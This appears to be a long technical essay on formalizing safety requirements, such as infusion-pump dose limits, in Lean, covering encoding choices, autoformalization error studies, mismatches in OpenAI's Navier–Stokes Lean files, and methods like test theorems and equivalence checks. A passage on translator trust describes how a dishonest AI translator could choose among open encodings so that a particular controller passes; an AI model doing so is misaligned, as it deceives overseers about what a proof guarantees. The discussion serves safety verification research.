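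This depends on the numbers in the problem. If the last numerator were 2.5 instead of 2, that sum would be −1/16 + 2.5/40, which is 0. On paper the new equation has one positive solution, about 13.03. In Lean, without the conditions, it has another at about 12.35, where the first denominator is zero. The formal statement compiles with or without the conditions, and both versions agree with the wording of the problem. Human experts reading the same sentence made opposite choices about the conditions, and only a calculation shows that the difference is harmless with the original numbers.

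Expert labels can also be wrong. *Fyan* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing whole documents, includes a retest on 300 of the 859 statements, half labelled faithful and half unfaithful. The retest compared two automatic judges, one that matches the source and the Lean text piece by piece and one that judges them directly. They disagreed on 67 statements. Under the original expert labels, the piece-by-piece judge was right on 22 of these and the direct judge on 45. Under a set of verified labels, the counts were 43 and 24, so at least 21 of the 67 labels changed, enough to reverse the result. The piece-by-piece judge is *Fyan*'s own, so it would be good to have someone else confirm the new labels.

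### What kinds of mistakes the systems make

Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts sort the failures of three systems on the miniF2F test problems. The published percentages are consistent with totals of 80 failures for Herald, 14 for Kimina and 92 for o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025.

| Type of failure (%) | Herald | Kimina | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 7.5 | 28.6 | 80.4 |
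| Part of the statement wrong or missing | 17.5 | 57.1 | 6.5 |
| Wrong type | 16.3 | – | – |
| Maximum or minimum wrongly expressed | 16.3 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Assumptions missing | 12.5 | – | 2.2 |
| Assumptions added | 3.8 | 7.1 | – |
| Other | 26.3 | – | 4.3 |

Compiling would have caught most of o4-mini's failures but few of Herald's. About one in six of Herald's failures involved a wrong type. That category includes the wrong type of number, but probably also other mismatches, such as a set in place of a function.

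A problem about a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one times a fixed ratio, shows how differently the systems can read one sentence. The second term is 2 and the fourth is 6, and the question asks for a possible first term. In different versions of the test:

- Kimina wrote that if ar = 2 and ar³ = 6, then a is 2√3/3 or −2√3/3.
- o4-mini wrote that there are numbers a and r with ar = 2, ar³ = 6 and a = −2√3/3.
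- Herald wrote that if a sequence has 2 as its second term and 6 as its fourth, its first term is 2√3/3 or −2√3/3.

Herald's statement is false because it omits that the sequence is geometric. The other two are true but differ in meaning. Kimina's rules out every other first term, while o4-mini's establishes only that one value is possible, which is closer to the question's meaning. The word "possible" in the question should have decided between these readings, but neither would be a mistake if the source had no such word.

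*FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems at several levels of difficulty, includes a count of errors in proofs rather than statements. Experts examined mathematically correct attempts that Lean had rejected. Trouble with Lean's rules appeared in 36 of 39 attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and in 70 of 71 by DeepSeek-R1. The formal proof departed from the model's earlier reasoning in only three of the 39 and none of the 71. These low counts cover only rejected attempts, so they leave out any departure that led to a valid proof, which Lean would have accepted.

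None of these studies isolates the four choices examined here, and none separately counts truncated subtraction, division by zero or rounding. The problems they use come mostly from algebra, number theory and analysis, where clocks and random processes seldom appear, so they provide almost no evidence about the encoding of time and probability. Like the list of corrections to *Formal Conjectures*, their error counts also omit encoding choices, because these agree with the source and so don't count as errors.

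The better evidence on silent choices comes from individual cases, such as the AI-written library for inverse problems, where one lemma left out infinite-dimensional spaces.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The most detailed evidence about a current frontier system comes from outside mathematicians. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up (become infinite) in finite time. It published the proof as a paper and in Lean, and described the Lean files as "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean files with the paper and found that they don't match.

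In one mismatch, the paper divides a smooth function F by a certain operator and claims to bound the first m derivatives of the result using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5.

The difference comes from a sum over waves. The proof splits F into waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. Dividing by the operator can magnify wave k by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and each spare derivative of F shrinks it by about the same factor. With four spare derivatives, one offsets the division and the other three leave terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³, whose sum is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ instead, so it needs one more derivative. F has derivatives of every order, so this weaker bound was enough to complete the Lean proof, but it doesn't establish the paper's claim.

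The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version has an extra term for how steeply the velocity varies, and the paper's bound can't be derived from the Lean version. The paper's proof cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a fact about the same operator that is easier to prove. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in the time interval, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

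Neither mismatch undermines the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean files don't verify the paper's proof, not that the proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

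Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that it took the team two weeks of detailed checking to notice the discrepancy, which OpenAI has confirmed. GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in just over three minutes, but the researchers had told it which lemma or bound to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation.

The paper states the four derivatives explicitly, so these are not encoding choices. That makes the case more worrying for the pump, because if a translation changes an explicit number without notice, readers have little reason to expect notice of choices that the source never mentions.

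OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing Retraction Watch. These corrections don't show how many of the Lean statements match the manuscripts. Checking that would require reviewing each result as the Navier–Stokes proof was reviewed.

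### Planning, optimization and scientific models

Researchers also use language models to describe practical tasks for planning software. A survey of 81 papers by Mensfelt and colleagues includes 16 on this. Most such work uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which a domain file lists the possible actions, each with its preconditions and effects, and a problem file gives the starting state and the goal. A separate program then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. One of the 16 papers defines the translator's task as generating a world model from a natural-language description, which is a small version of what ARIA wants.

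Choosing a PDDL version is an encoding choice. The basic version has steps but no durations, so "answer the alarm within five minutes" can only be encoded as a limit on the number of steps. Mensfelt and colleagues note that other versions support time and probability.

Standard PDDL also treats any fact missing from the starting state as false. Suppose a hospital's notes say that two patients are allergic to penicillin and that nobody knows whether the patient in bed 4 is. A translator who lists only the known allergies turns "unknown" into "not allergic", and the planner may schedule penicillin for bed 4. The translation still looks successful because the files are valid and the planner finds a plan.

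Translating an optimization model involves choosing whether each variable is continuous or an integer. Suppose a pharmacist needs at least 12 mg of a drug, which comes in 7 mg vials at £10 and 4 mg vials at £6. If the translator declares the numbers of vials as continuous, the cheapest order is 1.71 large vials for £17.14, which rounds up to two large vials for £20. If the translator declares them as integers, the cheapest order is three small vials for £18, which can't be reached by rounding the continuous answer.

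Some conclusions from the continuous model also hold when the pharmacist must buy whole vials. The continuous model allows every order of whole vials, so a proof in it that the drug costs at least £17 holds in both models, but a proof that £17.50 is enough holds only in the continuous one. If the pharmacist needs 14 mg, the choice of model makes no difference, because two large vials are the cheapest order in both. A solver reports an optimal answer in all of these cases.

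The published error rates come from competition and textbook mathematics, so applying them to scientific models requires some guesswork. Error rates for both humans and the smaller ReForm model were more than twice as high on ProofNet's undergraduate problems as on miniF2F's school and competition problems. If the rates rose because the undergraduate problems leave more background unstated, scientific models could be harder still. But someone formalizing a scientific model can often ask the people who built it, which a benchmark doesn't allow.

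The other difference would not show up in any error rate. A textbook theorem has a shared meaning to check a translation against, but "expected harm is below a bound" may have none until the clinicians and pharmacologists supply it.

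## Whether expert abstraction can be separated from translation

If a translator writes "expected harm" in Lean before the clinicians and pharmacologists have agreed on what it means, the translator has chosen the meaning for them. How serious a problem this is for the plan to split the work depends on how much of translation is mechanical, a term that needs a definition.

### A test for mechanical translation

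A translation is mechanical if any two competent translators working from the same source produce definitions that are provably equivalent for every value of the variables. Two translators who write the dose limit as D/w ≤ L and as D ≤ L·w fail this test, because the two inequalities disagree when w is 0 and the dose is positive. Comparing only the finished theorems would be too lenient, since any two theorems that Lean can prove imply each other. The translators may use different notation. For example, one can use kelvin and the other degrees Celsius, provided that someone states the conversion and proves that the results match.

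The test requires agreement between "any two" translators because agreement between one particular pair may show only a shared habit. Two copies of one language model, for example, might both write D/w ≤ L because both were trained on Mathlib. A translator used to PVS, which demands a proof that w is not zero, would have had to ask about the missing weight. A translation can also pass the test and still be false of the world, because competent translators will all reproduce a mistake in the source.

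Compilers, which translate programs from a language such as C into instructions for a processor, largely pass the test. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle distinguishes a program, which is a mathematical object with an unambiguous meaning, from code, the artifact that makes a device produce signals. Because the program already has a meaning, two compilers can produce very different instructions and both be right. However, C leaves some behavior unspecified. If a program adds the results of two functions and each function prints a message, the compiler may call either one first, so the messages can appear in either order. The C standard lists such cases, and programmers can avoid them, but nobody has such a list for English.

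A slide in Adobe's *Program Correctness* (2025) gives a short C++ function for solving ax² + bx + c = 0 and asks what could make it correct. As printed, the function returns

−b + sqrt(b\*b − 4\*a\*c)/2\*a

The brackets of the school formula are missing, so for x² − 3x + 2 = 0, whose solutions are 1 and 2, the function returns 3.5. Every compiler will faithfully reproduce this mistake. The slide also has four candidate descriptions of what the function should do:

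- It returns a solution.
- It returns a solution or the floating-point value NaN.
- It returns a solution, or NaN if the answer is outside the range that this function can compute.
- It returns a solution, no step overflows, and b² is greater than 4ac.

A programmer asked for "a function that solves quadratic equations" could start from any of these, but they are not equivalent. No function can meet the first for x² + 1 = 0, which has no real solution. A function that always returns NaN meets the second. The third defines success by what the function is able to do. The fourth, read as a condition on the input, excludes x² − 2x + 1 = 0, although 1 solves it. All four leave open what counts as a solution of x² = 2, since no floating-point number is exactly √2.

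### Sorting the four choices

In the pump and epidemic examples, the four choices sometimes leave the verdict unchanged, sometimes shift it by an amount that a transfer result can bound, and sometimes change what the theorem means.

| Choice | Same verdict | Difference bounded by a transfer result | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of number | 0.125 mg doses, stopping at 1 mg | 0.1 mg doses, stopping at 0.95 mg | 0.1 mg doses, stopping at exactly 1 mg |
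| Kind of time | A nurse must respond within 5 minutes | A steady infusion that stops early to allow for the gap between readings | The drug level just before an injection, or just after |
| Undefined values | Software that provably starts only with a positive weight | – | A missing weight |
| Probability | A controller that is safe for every clearance rate in the range | An outbreak that starts with many cases | A uniform clearance rate, or a uniform final amount |

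No kind of choice in the table always belongs in the same column. For example, whether the choice between real and floating-point numbers matters depends on the size of the dose and the stopping rule, so a translator can't tell from the kind of choice alone whether to ask the experts about it.

The middle column has no entry for undefined values because the errors they produce are not small. A margin can cover the slight changes caused by rounding and short time steps. But Mathlib defines 50/0 as 0 and floating-point arithmetic returns infinity, and no margin covers that difference, so someone has to exclude the case or choose a value for it.

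Choices can also hide inside other choices. An engineer who specifies single-precision floating point may not realize that this leaves open how to handle results smaller than 2⁻¹²⁶. Standard arithmetic stores them with reduced precision, while TensorFlow, the machine-learning package that Murray avoided, replaces them with 0 and has no supported way to turn this off.

Murray's solution is a bound that covers both behaviours. The standard analysis allows each single-precision multiplication an absolute error of about 2⁻¹⁵⁰ when the result is very small, and allows no such error for additions. Murray raises the allowance to 2⁻¹²⁶ for every operation, so a certificate proved with it holds whichever way the software treats tiny numbers. The new allowance is about 17 million times larger, but it is still only about 10⁻³⁸, so the change should lose negligibly few certificates. Murray has not yet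 checked this extension by machine.

### The argument that the work separates

Numerical software is the best precedent for separating expert abstraction from translation. Pharmacologists give programmers their equations, and the programmers choose number formats and step sizes without consulting them about each choice. The software is still useful, which suggests that the same division of work could succeed when the equations are written in Lean.

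In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), Dalrymple (as davidad) proposed that AI "modellers" write most of the formal world model. This would reduce the human work to "something more like code review and natural-language feedback". He later called the draft largely outdated, but ARIA's programme kept the idea that people audit formal models that AI systems help write.

Dalrymple himself raised the objection that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He hoped that the best formal descriptions would be surprisingly compact. He also pointed to Google, where he wrote that at least three people had reviewed each of several billion lines of code. AI assistants could help too, but he warned that reading a language model's account of a formal text can't replace understanding the text, because such accounts are often untrue.

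*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), written for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, also gives some theoretical support for separation. It distinguishes two relationships in a computer system, one between the program or formal description and a model, and the other between the model and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of the first, but nobody has a theory of the second. The division of labour in the safety plans therefore looks sensible, because scientists handle the relationship between model and world, while AI systems handle the one between description and model, which logicians already understand.

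But the logicians' theory applies only once the model is a mathematical object. Smith notes that the designers of a computer system usually never hold the model in their hands, because it is purely abstract. The pump's translator likewise receives only sentences and equations that the experts wrote about a mathematical object. Part of the translator's job is to get from those to a definite model.

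The comparison with numerical software also leaves out how people come to rely on software. Smith observes that they usually accept a program because it has worked well in its intended setting for some time, and that a proof is at best extra insurance. Google's engineers can run the code they review, and a program that treated missing weights badly would probably produce an absurd dose during testing. A requirement in Lean may never run, and once the proof succeeds, nobody has a reason to look at the requirement again.

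Another defence is to make the model cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to over-approximate where feasible, including every relevant effect that could occur and probably some that couldn't. Predictions can then be imprecise and still support a guarantee. If the pump's model allows for clearance rates well outside the range seen in patients, perhaps that margin will cover a small difference in encoding.

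The rounding errors in Murray's altered networks could exceed the slack in the real-number certifier. Caution can therefore make an encoding choice harmless only when the slack is larger than the error, and someone has to prove that it is. Caution doesn't help with the missing weight, because widening the range of clearance rates leaves 50/0 equal to 0.

### The argument that it does not

The opposing view is that translators repeatedly have to answer questions the experts never knew were open. Smith gives the example of a program that splits a number C into factors A and B, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer then requires that neither factor be 1, and the program could now return −1 and −14.

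Smith uses the example to show how hard it is to write down what one intends. It also contains an encoding choice that he doesn't discuss, the type of A and B. If they are natural numbers, −1 and −14 are impossible. If they are real numbers, 4 and 3.5 meet the amended specification. Someone who wants the factors of 14 has probably never considered 3.5 and wouldn't think to exclude it, so the translator has to know what factoring is for.

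His other example is a contract for building a refrigerator. The contract can specify the temperature, volume and power consumption, but a customer could still put a switched-on toaster inside and complain that the refrigerator was too warm. Contracts work because people interpret them using common sense that nobody could write out in full. For the pump, that includes knowing that a recorded weight of zero means nobody entered the weight. Someone can be fluent in Lean and still lack this knowledge about hospitals.

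Some critics of guaranteed-safe AI make a broader complaint. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, sees a substantial difficulty in each of the gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. He also says that treating a neural network's floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions completely irrelevant. Murray's repaired certifier shows that this is too strong, because it still relies on a real-number proof, but somebody had to notice that the certifier also needed a second proof about rounding.

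Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a developer who uses a world model still has to show that it matches the world, and he would rather spend that effort analysing threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is a good answer for abstractions but a weaker one for encoding choices, since the rule that 50/0 is 0 is explicit only to a reader who knows Mathlib. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect that writing a model by hand would give the best understanding of its assumptions.

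The underlying doubt is older than AI safety. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979), who criticised the aims of program verification, opened their paper with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser about how anyone can show that a precise definition is the same as the vague intuition it is supposed to match. Smith concluded that a so-called proof of correctness shows only that a program and a specification are compatible, and wanted computer scientists to call it "relative consistency". The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, agrees that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

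The philosopher Rudolf Carnap would have said that Rosser's question has no exact answer. In 1950 he called replacing a vague concept with a precise one "explication". He argued that because the old concept is vague, nobody can prove the new one right or wrong. People can only judge how satisfactory it is, for instance by how closely it resembles the old concept and how fruitful it is in science. On this view, two excellent translators could give "expected harm" different meanings, and more skill in Lean would not settle which was correct.

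### Separation by degrees

Carnap's view allows some parts of a vague sentence to be more open than others. In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel showed how an informal idea can sometimes determine a formal one exactly. His example was logical validity, the idea that a conclusion follows from its premises whatever they are about. He considered inferences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not" and "for all". Any inference that the usual proof rules derive is intuitively valid, and no intuitively valid inference has a counterexample among mathematical structures. Gödel had already proved that any inference without such a counterexample is derivable. Intuitive validity therefore coincides with both formal ideas, derivability and the absence of counterexamples.

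The same method works on the pump's dose limit, and shows how much of the sentence is open. Everyone would agree that a dose is within the limit if

w > 0 and D ≤ L·w

Everyone would also agree that a dose within the limit must satisfy

if w > 0, then D ≤ L·w

If no weight is negative, these two conditions differ only when w is 0. The clinicians' sentence therefore has a definite meaning for every patient with a recorded weight, and the translator needs to ask the clinicians only about the case where w is 0.

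The strongest argument for a position between the other two is that experts and translators can split the work if the translators recognize the open questions and send them back to the experts. Most open questions belong to a few familiar kinds, including the four examined here, and many leave visible signs in the formal text, such as a division or a type.

The clinicians don't need to read Lean to answer. The philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda judge a formalization by the inferences it permits. If an argument is valid in the formal version, people should also find it correct in ordinary language. In Mathlib, D/w ≤ L makes this argument valid: "The recorded weight is zero and the limit is positive, so a dose of 50 mg is within the limit." A clinician would reject that immediately. Dalrymple's 2022 draft describes a similar idea, in which AI systems generate scenarios that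 the formal model permits but its human authors would find very surprising.

A large model might contain hundreds of divisions, and experts who are asked about each one will soon approve them without reading. The table of choices suggests a way to ask fewer questions. If an AI system can prove that two encodings are equivalent, or that a transfer result covers the difference between them, nobody needs to ask the experts to choose.

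Hidden choices are harder to deal with. The division that mattered for the Riemann hypothesis was inside the definition of the zeta function, and TensorFlow's treatment of tiny numbers doesn't appear in the text of a model. There may be only a few kinds of choice, but nobody has shown that any list of them is complete.

The experts may also have no answer ready. If a translator asks whether the clearance rate has a distribution or only a range, the pharmacologists might need to collect more data or rethink what the guarantee is for. They would then be doing scientific work after supposedly finishing the model. Smith similarly observes that programmers who try to prove that a program meets its specification almost always have to change both. Experts and translators can still divide the work, but the experts can't finish before the translators begin.

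### How Murray produced the proofs

Murray's development of a certifier is a recent case of an expert dividing formal work with AI systems. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout the project, guiding and reviewing each step. The main ideas came from repeated discussions with these tools, first as pen-and-paper mathematics. Murray then used the tools to help turn that mathematics into Rocq, and audited the definitions, axioms and top-level theorem statements to check that they expressed the intended mathematics.

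This audit covered much less text than the proofs contain. The project introduces ten axioms, all about the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Rocq can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the lists for Murray's numbered results contain only these ten axioms and six from Rocq's standard library.

Auditing even a short list of axioms requires expertise. One axiom states that swapping a matrix's rows and columns leaves its norm unchanged. This is true of the spectral norm but not of every matrix norm. For example, another common norm is the largest row total of absolute values. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) then has norm 2, but swapping its rows and columns gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), which has norm 1. Rocq accepts the axiom without checking whether it is true, so the auditor has to know which norm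 the symbol stands for.

Reading the formal text was also not enough to connect it with a real machine. Murray ran single multiplications and additions through TensorFlow, compared the results with correctly rounded ones, and so discovered how it treats tiny numbers. The AI tools also helped write the unverified Python program that issues the certificates, so the audit of the Rocq statements did not cover everything the tools produced.

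The case shows that AI systems can do much of the writing while a human keeps control of what the theorems mean. But Murray could read both the mathematics and the Rocq statements, and was unlikely to overlook the choice between real and floating-point numbers because the difference between them was the subject of the research. A clinician who audits a pump model in Lean would have neither advantage. The account is also Murray's own, and it doesn't record how often the audit changed a definition or statement.

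### How capable and trustworthy the translator must be

If translation were entirely mechanical, an untrusted translator fluent in the formal language would be enough. Any competent second translation would be provably equivalent to an honest first one, so failure to prove the two equivalent would suggest error or manipulation.

If translation requires scientific judgment, the AI system has to know enough pharmacology to see that a question is open and enough about hospitals to answer it sensibly. No proof checker can verify such answers. Dalrymple's plan for ARIA caps the AI systems that help write the world model at roughly human ability. A weaker system is easier to supervise, but it may overlook more of the questions it should have asked.

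Unsettled choices also let a dishonest AI system influence what gets proved. If a requirement leaves twenty independent yes-or-no questions open, it has more than a million formal versions, all consistent with the source. A system trying to get a particular controller to pass could choose a version that the controller satisfies. The proof would be valid, and nothing the system wrote would contradict the experts. Mechanical choices don't give the system this opportunity, because all the versions are equivalent.

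A translator that sends choices back to the experts needs to recognize and report what the source leaves open, which is a narrower ability than making those choices well. An untrusted system can do some of this work. If it claims that a choice makes no difference, it can attach a proof of equivalence or a transfer result for the proof assistant to check. But the proof assistant can't check that the system has reported every choice, so people must either trust that it has or find any missing ones by other means.

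## Methods for finding and checking encoding choices

In version 2.0 of ARIA's thesis, Ammann asks for tools that help people find unreported choices. Because trust ends up depending on specifications and assumptions, Ammann wants auditing tools that point reviewers to edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Other tools should help experts state what they know only partly or tacitly, and let reviewers trace where a choice came from. A run-time monitor would compare what happens in use with the model. For the pump, it could raise an alarm if a weight of 0 arrives when the model assumes a positive one. These are aims for a programme that runs until the end of 2027.

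Several methods already exist. The table lists four that can reveal an unreported choice.

| Method | Kind of number | Kind of time | Undefined values | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof obligations | No | No | Yes | Only where a formula needs a condition |
| Test theorems | If someone tests a threshold | If someone tests between steps | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing two formalizations | If the translators differ | If the translators differ | If the translators differ | If the translators differ |
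| Translating into plain language | If the text names the types | If the text names the types | If the text gives the library's conventions | If the text says what has a distribution |

Asking the experts, keeping a written record and proving the result under several encodings all deal with choices that somebody has already found.

### Proof obligations for undefined expressions

A proof obligation is a condition that a tool generates and the user has to prove. In PVS, even theorem statements produce them, as Paulson explains. For example, the pump estimates how fast a patient clears the drug as log(A₁/A₂)/t. A checker like PVS would require proofs that A₂ is not 0, that A₁/A₂ is positive and that t is not 0. If a faulty sensor can return 0 or a negative number, the translator can't prove the first two, which shows that the formula doesn't cover faulty sensors.

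The method also works for probability if the library attaches conditions to its functions, as Prosa does for conditional probability. It doesn't reveal a choice between real and floating-point numbers, or between continuous and discrete time, because the expressions can be well defined either way.

An obligation requires the translator to handle the missing weight but doesn't specify how. The version "if w > 0, then D/w ≤ L" satisfies the obligation but allows any dose when the weight is missing.

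Lean's ordinary division does not require a proof that the divisor is nonzero, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes checkers that look for such proofs. They search a statement for risky operations, such as divisions, logarithms and subtractions of natural numbers. For each operation, they try to prove the condition it needs from the statement's assumptions, and they report the operation only if this fails. The checkers reported 4,833 findings across 13 versions of five problem collections, which contain 10,318 problems, including many duplicates. These findings included 1,518 possible divisions by zero and 796 possible truncated subtractions. Only 398 findings came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong, and half of those concerned axioms in a single collection.

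The rest are warnings, many of them false alarms. A checker can miss a condition that is already met, for example when a variable's type contains only positive numbers. In the ProverBench collection, a language model that read the surrounding code cut the findings from 427 to 277 without discarding any confirmed problem.

Lean users have also collected the library's surprising conventions by hand. Voss (2025), in *Documenting lean pitfalls*, asked for comments on a draft guide, and the Lean community put the guide on its website that June. Another user's call for a document that would keep AI researchers from embarrassing themselves partly inspired it. Besides integer division and junk values, the guide covers a family of types whose arithmetic wraps around. If a translator stores the hour of the day in the type with 24 values, 23 + 2 is 1, so a dose due two hours after 11 p.m. appears to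 be due 22 hours before it.

Comments on the draft revealed a problem with how Mathlib writes a minimum over a set. In ordinary mathematical notation, the lowest drug level during a treatment depends only on times within the treatment. Mathlib's usual notation ranges over all times and uses 0 for times outside the treatment, so the lowest level comes out as 0 even if the patient's level never falls below 2 mg. A requirement that the level fall to 1 mg at some point would then always pass.

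Participants also asked whether the "papercut linter", a tool for warning users about such surprises, could flag some of these cases. Damiano Testa replied that it was dormant because he had got stuck on making it use local context. A warning about D/w is of little use if the tool can't determine whether w is positive. The 2026 checkers try to prove this.

In the discussion Inoue opened, Yury Kudryashov suggested a layer of partial functions, which would be a more thorough remedy. A translator could then specify whether an equation means that both sides are defined and equal, or that whenever the right side is defined, the left side is too and they are equal. A companion tool would convert each statement into ordinary Mathlib, so that existing theorems could be used to prove it. But Kudryashov ranked the project below almost any effort to formalize a nice theorem. That is reasonable for mathematicians,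 but a safety engineer might rank the two differently.

### Test theorems

A test theorem applies a definition to one case and states the verdict that the experts expect. Clinicians would reject a dose of 50 mg for a patient with no recorded weight, so the translator adds this line to the Lean file:

example : ¬ DoseOK 50 0 0.1

Here "example" introduces an unnamed theorem, and ¬ means "not". If DoseOK is defined as D / w ≤ L, nobody can prove the line, because Lean can prove the opposite. If DoseOK is defined as D ≤ L * w, the proof is short.

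Similar tests can check how probability was encoded. One test checks that the requirement rejects the harm that doubles with every unanswered alarm. It fails if the translator used Mathlib's general-purpose integral, which makes the expected harm 0. Another checks that every permitted world model assigns probability 1 to the set of all outcomes, and it fails if the encoding permits the zero measure. To find out which kind of number was used, a test can check that adding ten copies of 0.1, one at a time, gives exactly 1. This is true for real numbers and false in double precision, so the result shows which arithmetic the model uses.

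Testing how a model represents time requires more care. One test asks for the drug level halfway through the first step. If time is a natural number, Lean rejects `A 0.5`, and the error shows that the model has no such moment. But Lean accepts `A (1/2)`, because division of natural numbers rounds down to 0, so the test uses the level at the start of treatment instead.

Programmers already test specifications like this in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which the verifier uses only a program's specification, not its code. If the verifier can't confirm the expected answer, the specification may be too weak to determine it. The tests were effective at revealing incomplete conditions on a program's results.

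Language models can suggest the cases. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) prompts a model to attack a Lean specification with inputs such as zero, maximum values and empty arrays. The statement checker in *Seed-Prover 1.5* uses a list of junk values to check whether any of them makes a statement that is true in ordinary mathematics fail in Lean. This check suits a system built to prove theorems, but the pump needs the opposite check, since a junk value makes its requirement hold in Lean.

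Ordinary mathematics has edge cases too. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) includes the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains its limit points.) The Lean version labelled faithful also requires the set to be nonempty, which the sentence doesn't mention. The empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum, so testing the empty set would show that the condition is necessary.

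Test theorems are worth keeping in the file because Lean rechecks them whenever somebody recompiles the model with a new version of Mathlib. In the discussion that Voss started, Alex Meiburg proposed adding such a file to Mathlib itself to document its junk values. Tests still cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

### Comparing two formalizations

Two translators can formalize the same text independently, and a solver can then search for a case where the results disagree. If one writes D/w ≤ L and the other D ≤ L·w, the solver can return a missing weight and a dose of 50 mg. If one uses real-numbered time and the other whole-numbered time, their definitions have visibly different types before anyone attempts a proof. The method can reveal any of the four choices if the translators make it differently.

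The published test closest to the pump concerns hemodialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) presents VERIMED, a system that formalizes each requirement several times and compares the versions with an SMT solver. For 12 of 64 requirements, it produced versions that were not equivalent. After the wording was clarified using the solver's examples of disagreement, each of the 12 produced a single version. This shows that the system formalizes the new wording consistently, but not that clinicians would choose that wording. VERIMED leaves the final text for the user to edit.

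Agreement on the other 52 requirements is harder to interpret, because repeated runs of the same model tend to make the same choices. Suppose a model writes D/w ≤ L in 80 per cent of its attempts and D ≤ L·w in the rest. If the attempts are independent, two of them differ 32 per cent of the time, and ten include both forms, revealing the choice, 89 per cent of the time. If the model writes D/w ≤ L in 99 per cent of attempts, ten reveal the choice less than 10 per cent of the time. A second translator with a different background may reveal more choices than many extra runs.

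People also make different encoding choices. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), which concerns rules about who may see which records, notes that two human annotators sometimes assigned the same sentence different types of rule. For instance, an annotator can classify "the system displays X" as an assignment or an obligation, depending on their convention.

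An equivalence check should compare definitions with their variables left open, not finished theorems. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) includes 50 pairs of unrelated theorems that pass as equivalent because Lean can prove both theorems in each pair. One pair is n × 1 = n for natural numbers and s = s for strings of text.

For finished theorems, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, propose a stricter relation, under which two statements count as equivalent only if a chain of permitted steps leads from each to the other. The steps include rearranging the logic and rewriting with an equation from Mathlib whose conditions can be proved. A translator can therefore turn D/w ≤ L into D ≤ L·w only where the statement guarantees that the weight w is positive.

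Li and colleagues also had a language model write proofs of equivalence. Under two of four prompts, the model proved both directions for about two in five of the pairs that were not equivalent. Their program then checked each proof for forbidden steps. It accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, and under the best prompt it accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent ones. But the program compares a statement with a trusted formal reference, so it misses any mistake copied from the reference. Similarly, comparing two translations won't reveal a missing weight if both translators left it out.

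### Translating the formal text into plain language

Experts who can't read Lean can read a translation of it. Whoever translates should see only the formal text, because someone who also has the original sentence may repeat its wording. Since a literal translation of D / w ≤ L hides the choices, a more useful one includes the types and the library's conventions:

*D, w and L are real numbers, and w may be 0. D divided by w, which counts as 0 when w is 0, is at most L.*

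A clinician has something to object to in that version.

Translations from Lean into plain language can be fairly accurate. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean and also translates Lean into plain language. Experts judged its treatment unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Translation into plain language contributed to only four of these 40 cases, and the main problem was the translation into Lean. In 12 cases, the system corrected a student's small slip, such as forgetting to swap a matrix's rows and columns, because the Lean text would not otherwise compile.

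A fluent explanation is weak evidence of accuracy. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) tested how consistently language models explain formal access rules and how well they reconstruct them. The reasoning models scored between 90.7 and 96.0 per cent for consistent explanations, but the share of reconstructions equivalent to the original ranged from 36.0 to 93.7 per cent. Claude reconstructed the rules poorly despite explaining them well.

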